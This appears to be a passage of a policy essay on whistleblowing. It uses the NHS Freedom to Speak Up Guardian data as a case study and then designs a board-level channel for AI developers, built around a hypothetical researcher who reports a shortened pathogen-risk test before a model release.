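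A guardian combines the ombudsman and the periodic report, two of the arrangements that people call board-level. If the pathogen researcher worked in a hospital, she could explain the weak test to the guardian in person, and the guardian could raise it with the non-executive director without asking her manager.

Francis recommended that the chief executive appoint the guardian, who remains an employee of the trust and so depends on an executive. Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians and found that 33 had been appointed informally, often after a senior manager or board member approached them personally. One new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was also the guardian, so a worker with a concern about nursing would have had to raise it with the person in charge of nursing.

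### More cases, less confidence

Guardians handled 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. The National Guardian's Office, which trained guardians and published their figures, took the latest total as a sign of increased confidence. But the number of guardians also grew, from about 200 in 2017 to more than 1,500, as the role spread from trusts to hospices, family doctors and private providers. Much of the growth in cases may reflect the larger number of people taking them.

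By contrast, the staff survey's score for speaking up fell from 6.45 out of 10 in 2024 to 6.37 in 2025, the lowest in five years, even though guardians had handled almost twice as many cases in 2024/25 as in 2021/22. Declining trust in managers may have led staff to use guardians more often.

Guardians also count cases differently. The official guidance tells them to record a separate case for each person who speaks up, even when several raise the same problem, but most of the guardians Jones and colleagues interviewed did not follow it. One counted 10 to 12 people with the same concern as a single case, and others left out anything they passed on to another department. If all six people who knew about the pathogen test complained, a guardian would report either six cases or one to the board, depending on how they counted.

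Between April and September 2025, 17 percent of the 18,113 cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, and 42 percent involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour. (A case can fall into several categories.) The share for patient safety was higher in 2019/20, at 23 percent, but such cases have since become more frequent. There were about 3,700 in all of 2019/20 and 3,083 in just those six months of 2025. Directors who looked only at the percentage could think that staff had become less willing to report dangers to patients.

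Twelve percent of the 2025 cases were anonymous, compared with 58 percent of the reports that NAVEX's clients received in 2016. This shows that a confidential route can attract thousands of reporters who are willing to tell at least one person who they are. The gap doesn't prove that people prefer to give their name to a guardian, because hospital staff and company employees differ in many ways.

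### How many people suffer for speaking up

Guardians recorded detriment, the NHS's term for retaliation, in 475 of the 18,113 cases, or 2.6 percent. The definition is broad and includes unfavourable shifts, missed promotions and shunning by colleagues. The figure does not measure the risk of going to a guardian.

The 2.6 percent figure is too high in that it includes cases where the guardian's involvement did not cause the harm. Several guardians told Jones and colleagues that people had come to them only after raising a concern with a manager and suffering afterwards. The figure also misses some harm, which makes it too low, because a manager may retaliate after the guardian has closed the case, and many people never reply when the guardian asks how things turned out. One guardian had heard back from 33 of 89 people.

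The same problem affects the most favourable figure in the National Guardian's Office's report, that 74 percent of people who gave feedback would speak up again. That figure is based on 5,304 responses from a period with 18,113 cases. If each response came from a different case, the true share across all cases could be anywhere from 22 to 92 percent, depending on how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

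Jones and colleagues saw a discrepancy between two earlier figures. Guardians had recorded detriment in 5 percent of cases in 2018/19, yet 68 percent of the guardians interviewed said that workers suffered for speaking up. The figures can be reconciled because the first is a share of cases and the second is a share of guardians. Suppose a guardian handles 24 cases, roughly the average for that year, and each has a 5 percent chance of involving detriment. The chance that the guardian sees at least one such case is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. The interviews therefore do not show that the 5 percent is too low, though it may be, given how many people do not reply.

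General workforce surveys, such as those run by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, avoid some of these problems because workers themselves say whether they reported misconduct and whether they suffered for it. But workers can be wrong about their managers' reasons, and those who have left are hard to reach. Suppose 100 employees report a concern and managers retaliate against 20 of them, 10 of whom leave. If the 90 who remain all judged their managers' reasons correctly, a survey of them would show a retaliation rate of 11 percent. If 8 of the 80 who faced no retaliation wrongly blamed an ordinary setback on their report, the survey would show 18 cases among 90 people, or 20 percent. This matches the true rate only because the two errors cancel out, which readers of the survey could not know.

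Such surveys also ask about misconduct, so they would probably miss the pathogen researcher, whose colleagues broke no rule.

### Time, rooms and curious directors

The evaluation by Jones and colleagues is the most thorough study of the guardian role. The researchers interviewed 87 guardians and spent three months in each of six trusts, where they watched meetings and talked to board members, union representatives and workers who had spoken up.

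The study found that most trusts had invested very little in the role. Of the 87 guardians, 44 had a day a week or less for it, and only 11 worked as guardians full time. Senior managers had told one guardian to expect one or two concerns a year, but many more arrived. Another resigned partly because the trust provided no private room, so the guardian had had to discuss a worker's concern outside in the rain.

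A shortage of time can also distort what directors learn. One guardian with no time for the role did not advertise it, because they could not have dealt with the concerns that followed. The trust's directors would have seen few cases and might have concluded that staff had few concerns. Directors of an AI developer could make the same mistake if they appoint an ombudsman for one day a week.

The most important finding for a board-level channel is that access to leaders was not enough. In some trusts the guardian had an office near the executives and could see them easily, but workers' concerns led to little change. Jones and colleagues thought leaders' curiosity mattered more. In the better trusts, leaders looked for problems and compared the guardian's figures with other information, while leaders elsewhere received the figures and did not look further.

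This explanation is plausible and fits the case of Theranos, where George Shultz heard his grandson's warning in person and ordered no test. But it rests on six trusts, and the researchers judged curiosity partly by how leaders treated the guardian's work, so cause and result are hard to separate. They also acknowledged that the people who agreed to talk may have been more favourable to guardians than others were, which makes their criticism of the resources more convincing.

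The study began in 2018, when the role was new, but the problems seem to have lasted. *Future of F2SU*, by a consultant who studied the role for a master's degree almost nine years after it began, describes similar differences in time, resources and support. In the year to March 2026, guardians made 184 support calls to the National Guardian's Office. More than a third were for help with the role itself, often about too little protected time or support from leaders.

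Some trusts improved what they could control. Dorset HealthCare, which runs community and mental health services, made training on speaking up compulsory in 2024, and the share of staff who had completed it rose from 33 to 89 percent within two years. This increase does not show that staff trust the channel. AI developers could require the same training at little expense, and AIWI's interviews suggest that many of their employees need it.

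Guardians also seem to have trouble reaching people with insecure jobs. In a review published in March 2026, the National Guardian's Office found that 60 percent of temporary workers felt they had no voice in the NHS. Some feared losing future shifts if they spoke up. Contractors who test models for AI developers may have the same fear, and SB 53 does not protect them.

### The missing comparison

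Jones and colleagues wanted to find out which kinds of guardian worked best, but concluded that trusts had set up the role so differently that comparing guardians' performance was a "moot exercise". A trust might record many cases because its staff are frightened, because its guardian is well known, or because its guardian counts every telephone call as a case.

It is even harder to tell what would have happened without guardians. The government required every trust to have one at about the same time, so there were no similar trusts without guardians to compare them with. An index based on four staff survey questions rose from 75.5 percent in 2015 to 78.7 percent in 2019, and the National Guardian's Office concluded that the NHS had much to celebrate. But the index starts before the first guardians took up the role, and the scandal at Mid Staffordshire led to many other changes in the same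 years.

If the government had introduced guardians in randomly chosen trusts first and in the rest two years later, researchers could have compared the two groups. Even that would not have isolated the value of reaching the board, because a guardian also brings publicity, a sympathetic listener and help with procedures. To isolate it, some guardians would have had to report only to executives and others to directors, with the same hours and training. Neither the guardian studies nor AIWI's survey makes such a comparison, so they do not show whether a board-level channel at an AI developer works better than a good compliance department.

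### The end of the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025, a government-commissioned review of patient safety by Penny Dash recommended giving the responsibilities of the National Guardian's Office to healthcare providers and to NHS England, which oversees the health service. The office closed on June 30, 2026. Trusts must still have guardians, because the role remains in the standard NHS contract for 2026/27.

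NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements. NHS England took over the national data, the basic training and support for individual guardians. Trusts and other providers became responsible for their guardians' psychological support and all other training. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, will check what trusts do. The public register of guardians closed, and the programme of national reviews that had produced the findings on temporary workers ended. Many people NHS England consulted thought those reviews had not achieved their aims.

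Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to speak up. Some people in the consultation also feared that guardians would be reluctant to ask a regulator for advice. NHS England has promised to keep the staff who advise guardians separate from those who handle whistleblowers' disclosures. The old office was not fully independent, because NHS England and the Care Quality Commission funded it. But it could publish unwelcome findings under its own name, and in its last annual report it criticised the gap between inviting concerns and acting on them.

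Researchers will also have less data, because NHS England has paused for 2026/27 its national collection of figures from independent providers and from primary care services, including family doctors. Those two groups had 670 of the 1,519 registered guardians in March 2026.

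## Designing a channel, step by step

Suppose five days have passed since the researcher in the pathogen example wrote to her manager. The release is now nine days away, and she has learned why her colleagues spent so little time testing the model. They had planned to test it for ten days but stopped after four with the vice-president's approval, which the company's procedure allows. Six testers, including her, know that the testing was cut short. She decides to tell the directors that the company does not know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

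Experts on reporting systems usually measure them against ISO 37002, the international standard, and a set of principles from Transparency International. Neither is binding, and according to Speeki, which sells assessments against ISO 37002, companies cannot be certified for following it.

### Who may report, and what counts

California's SB 53 requires a developer to open its channel to covered employees, but a company could go further and admit all its staff, or anyone who learns of a danger through their work. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol 2022), Transparency International's set of principles, recommends the widest option, which includes contractors, former staff and job applicants. That suits AI developers, because contractors do some of their red-teaming. The main drawback is that a company can't promise outsiders as much protection as its employees. It can forbid a manager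 to end a contract early, but it may never learn why the manager chose a different testing firm the next year.

The researcher's concern involves no broken rule, but both guides would cover it. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions "that can cause harm", including future harm to public health and safety. Terracol's definition is similar. But if the researcher has to describe "the wrongdoing" on a form, she may accuse the vice-president of more than she believes he did.

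The reporting form could ask which decision the company is about to make, who approved the evidence for it, what is wrong with that evidence, and what harm could follow. No study has tested such a form, so this suggestion is based on judgement. Directors would receive some mistaken reports from sincere specialists, but having to provide evidence should discourage people who only want to reopen an argument.

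### Where the report arrives

If the researcher writes to a named independent director, nobody can reword her report before it reaches the director. But a part-time director may be travelling when only nine days remain, and an inexperienced one may show the report to the wrong person. At Barclays, the chief executive received a copy of a letter about himself within two days.

An outside lawyer would know how to interview the employee and preserve evidence, but the lawyer's client is the company. AIWI criticised OpenAI's 2026 policy for giving no assurance that the company won't claim attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report. Such a claim could weaken an employee's case if she later sued for retaliation. A board committee that wants a lawyer should at least hire one who does no work for management.

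A vendor's hotline is open at all hours and can let the company exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. Its weakness is the operator. In a pilot, Soltes found that operators wrote down the same telephone report very differently. Terracol would limit a vendor to receiving reports, passing on replies and perhaps investigating, so that the company stays responsible for the outcome.

The best arrangement is probably a vendor's website that sends a researcher's report, unedited, to two independent directors at once, so that one can act if the other is unreachable. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether employees prefer an outside operator, so the reason to use one is to keep managers from reading reports first. The directors can check that the channel works by filing test reports, including one on a Friday night.

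### Anonymity among six people

If the vice-president heard about the report and suspected all six testers equally, he would have a one in six chance of guessing who filed it. If he knew that two of them had recommended stopping early and a third had been on leave, his chance would rise to one in three. In this case he may not need to guess, because the researcher has already emailed the same criticism to her manager. Terracol recommends that companies warn employees that if they have already raised a concern with colleagues, those colleagues may trace a report to them.

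The researcher might therefore do better giving her name to the two directors in confidence. They could then call her with questions, and they would know whom to protect. Terracol cites NAVEX figures in which companies substantiated 50 percent of named reports and 39 percent of anonymous ones, though named reporters may have had stronger evidence.

A company should accept anonymous reports. Terracol cites a 2015 survey of French employees in which 20 percent said they would report only anonymously. How directors treat such reports is unknown, because a journal retracted the only published experiment on the question.

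Whichever the researcher chooses, not everyone who reads her report needs to know her name. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, ICC (2022), only the people who receive or follow up reports would know a reporter's identity. The two directors may need to know it, but the rest of the committee can judge the evidence without it.

The other five testers need protection too, since the vice-president may blame the wrong one. Terracol and ISO both protect people wrongly suspected of reporting. Terracol also treats trying to identify a reporter as retaliation. OpenAI dropped its ban on such attempts from its policy in 2026.

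### Keeping the report from the people it questions

The vice-president should not receive the report, sort it or choose who investigates it. SB 53 lets a company withhold a report from an officer only if the employee alleges wrongdoing, and the researcher has not alleged any. A developer could go further and exclude anyone whose decision an employee questions, along with that person's staff. Because the form records who approved the evidence, the vendor's software could apply this rule before anybody reads the report.

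The directors should still hear from the vice-president once they have secured the test records. He may have had a good reason to stop the test, and Terracol would presume him innocent and give him the right to respond.

It is harder to decide when to tell the chief executive. He did not shorten the test, but he wants the launch, and the vice-president works for him. If the directors never tell him, they may miss a fact that would quickly settle the matter. They could compromise by telling him once they have the records, without giving him the text of the report, but this is also a judgement call.

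Neither guide offers directors much help with a report about the chief executive. Terracol puts the head of the organisation in overall charge of the reporting system. She asks for a procedure for reports about the officer who runs the system, but sets no rule for reports about the head. Speeki's *Is your company bought in on the whistleblowing programme?* summarises ISO 37002 as requiring top management to ensure an impartial investigation whoever the subject is, so executives would be responsible for the impartiality of investigations into themselves.

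A developer should therefore add its own rule that independent directors take over any case about the chief executive. At Anthropic, the rule would also have to exclude the president, who sits on the board. If a report is about one of the two directors who receive reports, it should go only to the other.

### Who sorts reports and who checks the evidence

Somebody has to decide how quickly each report needs attention. Compliance staff know the company well, but they answer to an executive. An outside firm is more independent but may not know which tests matter. A company could also employ a reporting officer whom the board committee appoints and pays, and whom only the committee can dismiss. That is expensive, and colleagues may be wary of the officer. Terracol proposes that such an officer report to both the board and the chief executive, but does not specify who should set the officer's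 pay.

ISO describes triage as categorising, prioritising and assigning reports. A developer could limit the officer to those tasks, so that the officer could label the researcher's report as routine but could not withhold its text from the two directors. Given the arithmetic of triage, reports that challenge an executive should reach the directors unsorted.

The directors then need someone who can judge a biology test. They could borrow a specialist from another team, who would know the company's tools but might hope to work for the vice-president later. They could look for an outsider when a case arises, but finding one and agreeing a contract could easily take more than nine days. It would be faster to sign contracts with several specialists in advance and give the committee a yearly budget that management cannot cut. The Future of Life Institute listed standing agreements with outside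 specialists as an option in its 2025 survey, and none of the developers that answered selected it.

The specialists also need permanent access to the records of every safety test. If a director has to ask the vice-president's team for the records of this test, the team will know that somebody has complained, and it can delay handing over the records. The drawback is that a few more people can see sensitive data.

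The researcher might want advice before she reports. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent specialists questions without revealing confidential information. A specialist who didn't know the details could still tell her whether four days is a normal length for such a test. A company could also offer a similar service of its own, and staff might feel safer using it after OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

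### Why a quarterly report comes too late

Under both Anthropic's policy and SB 53, directors may wait up to three months to hear about a concern. Suppose a board gets reports every 90 days, and the researcher files her concern nine days before the release, at a random point in the reporting cycle. The directors would have a 9 in 90, or 10 percent, chance of hearing about it before the release. On average they would hear 45 days after she files, which is 36 days after the release, and at worst 81 days after the release. Monthly reports would raise the chance of hearing in time to only 30 percent.

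The deadlines in the expert guides would not help her much. Terracol cites the EU's seven-day limit for acknowledging a report, which would leave two days before the release. It allows up to three months for the first substantive feedback. Speeki suggests acknowledging a report within three working days and says ISO 37002 calls for each step to be taken within a "reasonable time frame". These deadlines run from the day the report arrives, but before a launch they should be set by counting back from the release date.

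The guides also do not require directors to hear about an urgent concern. Wim Vandekerckhove, who helped write ISO 37002, told GAN Integrity in *ISO 37002 new whistleblowing management system standard* that the standard covers what people at board level need to do. Speeki's summary of those duties includes approving the policy, providing resources and reviewing information about the system "at planned intervals", but not reading a particular report before a particular decision.

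Speeki's *Am I the right person to manage the whistleblowing programme?* adds that staff should make ad hoc reports to the board about how well the system performs. Terracol comes closest to covering individual concerns by giving the reporting officer "direct and ready access to the board". The officer could therefore telephone a director about the researcher's report, but Terracol does not specify when the officer must do so.

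### An urgent route beside the periodic one

A developer could treat a report as urgent if the company plans to take a hard-to-reverse step within 30 days, the report would seriously weaken the evidence for that step if correct, and the harm could be severe. The researcher's report meets all three conditions. One director's agreement should be enough to classify a report as urgent, because a vote would take time. The nine days might then go as follows.

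| Days before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 | The vendor's system acknowledges the report and sends its full text to two independent directors |
| 8 | A director accepts it as urgent and calls in a specialist, who opens the test records |
| 7 to 5 | The specialist questions the researcher through the system and hears from the vice-president |
| 4 | The specialist drafts an opinion, and the researcher comments on it |
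| 3 | The board committee decides whether to release the model, delay it or restrict what it can do |
| 2 | The committee gives the researcher its decision and reasons |
| 1 | Independent directors from outside the committee hear any appeal |

These are calendar days. If the company counted only business days, a weekend would use up two of the nine.

A proper repeat of the test takes ten days. If the committee orders it three days before the planned release date, it will finish seven days after that date. If the directors start it as soon as they accept the report as urgent, it will finish only two days after that date. Starting early would alert the testing team, and it would waste some computing and staff time if the specialist found the original test adequate. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, saving five days is probably worth these drawbacks.

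The company also has to decide what happens if the committee has not finished by the release date. Letting the launch go ahead would give managers who want it a reason to answer questions slowly, but making it wait indefinitely could let one weak report block it. Once a director has accepted a report as urgent, the company could make the launch wait for up to seven days, and then require the full board to vote. That would allow time for the repeat test. Seven days is a guess, and the company should revise it after a few cases.

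Employees may call too many reports urgent. Suppose directors receive 20 urgent reports a year, spend an hour on each, and accept five, which take another ten hours each. The total is 70 hours a year, which two part-time directors could manage. If they received 100 and accepted 25, the total would be 350 hours, and the committee would need more members or stricter conditions for urgent reports.

The periodic route would continue alongside the urgent one. Every quarter, the directors would receive the text of all safety concerns, including those that employees had called urgent but a director had declined. The directors could notice patterns that no single urgent case would reveal.

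### The reply and the appeal

The NHS staff survey suggests that many employees keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. A reply that says only that the case is closed will not persuade the researcher otherwise. Terracol recommends telling whoever raised the concern which allegations the company investigated, what it concluded about each and what it will do. She would also let that person comment before the findings are final.

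This step is particularly useful in a technical dispute. The researcher may see at once that the specialist looked at the number of days and forgot the missing tools. The draft could also reveal information she isn't entitled to see, such as the results of other tests, but the specialist can leave those out.

Terracol also recommends letting both the reporter and the person whose conduct is in question appeal over the fairness and quality of the follow-up. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers such an appeal. Terracol does not discuss who should hear it when directors made the decision. Other independent directors could hear it within a day if they considered only whether the committee had misunderstood or ignored evidence, but they may be reluctant to contradict their colleagues. An outside reviewer would be more independent but would need more time to understand the case. With one day left,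 directors are the more practical choice, though this is again a judgement.

If the directors release the model anyway, they should tell the researcher why and, in case she still disagrees, remind her that she can go to the California attorney general.

### Checks for retaliation after the launch

OpenAI may check on an employee 30 to 45 days after it closes certain cases. That is too soon to detect most retaliation through an annual pay review. If the researcher reports in March and her manager writes her review in December, a check in May will come seven months before the review. Terracol suggests checks after three months, six months, a year and two years.

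At each check, an independent director could compare the researcher's pay, rating and duties with those of similar colleagues. If she reported anonymously, the director could only message her through the vendor's system, which she may no longer check. Terracol would also require whoever harmed a reporter's career to show clearly that the report was not a factor.

A company can do more by reviewing punishments before managers impose them, as Millstone's owner did. But if an independent director reviewed only decisions about these six testers, their manager would realise that one of them had reported something. The director should therefore review every dismissal, demotion and formal warning among staff who test models for safety. This would slow some justified decisions, and the director would have to be willing to approve them. ISO accepts that a company may still deal with a reporter's misconduct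 or poor performance if its action is unrelated to the report.

### Figures for the board and the public

The directors should track how many safety concerns reached them in time, how long each took to arrive, how often a concern led them to change a decision, and what happened to their test reports. According to Speeki, the indicators in ISO 37002 include past reporters' employment status and the reasons any of them left. Speeki also quotes the standard's warning that an absence of reports should raise questions about whether the system works.

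*Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025) offers companies a framework for collecting data on their whistleblowing systems. According to Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust*, the framework covers the number and type of reports, users' trust, retaliation and resources. Terracol's principles call for publishing figures every year.

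Publishing small numbers can reveal who was reported. If a developer announced one urgent report in a year when it delayed one launch, the vice-president would learn that somebody had reported him. To reduce this risk, the company could publish two-year totals or combine urgent reports with other safety concerns. Outsiders would learn less, but they could still see whether the company receives any safety concerns and how quickly directors read them.

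### Expertise, trust and secrecy

Most directors cannot judge a biology test, and a confident executive may persuade them that a sound warning is confused. But they only have to decide whether the company has enough evidence to release the model, not work out for themselves whether it is dangerous. A specialist can tell them what a four-day test leaves unknown, and a board can also recruit people who understand the subject, as OpenAI did with Kolter and Christiano. The directors' lack of expertise is still a problem when specialists disagree, because they must then choose how much risk to accept. Even so, they are better placed to make that choice than an executive whose own decision is in dispute.

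Managers may also stop trusting staff who can go over their heads, and Friebel and Raith's theory suggests they may even avoid hiring capable critics. A developer can reduce the damage by keeping managers as the normal route for technical disagreements. Terracol also wants line managers to receive reports, because employees most often turn to them first. Directors can help by asking about the test before they ask about the vice-president. Some managers will still resent the channel, but getting warnings about severe harm is worth that resentment.

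Companies also have good reason to worry about secrets, because a report about a biology test might contain details that would help an attacker, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Terracol would not exclude trade secrets from a reporting system, and suggests special channels with authorised staff for classified information. A developer could adapt that idea by keeping technical files off the vendor's system. The researcher would name the test and describe the missing days and tools in general terms. The specialist would then read the records on the company's own secure computers. The researcher wouldn't have to copy any files, so she would be less exposed to accusations of mishandling them.

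The directors and the specialist could still leak what they read. But employees who have no channel to the directors may go to a journalist, who has no duty to keep the company's secrets.
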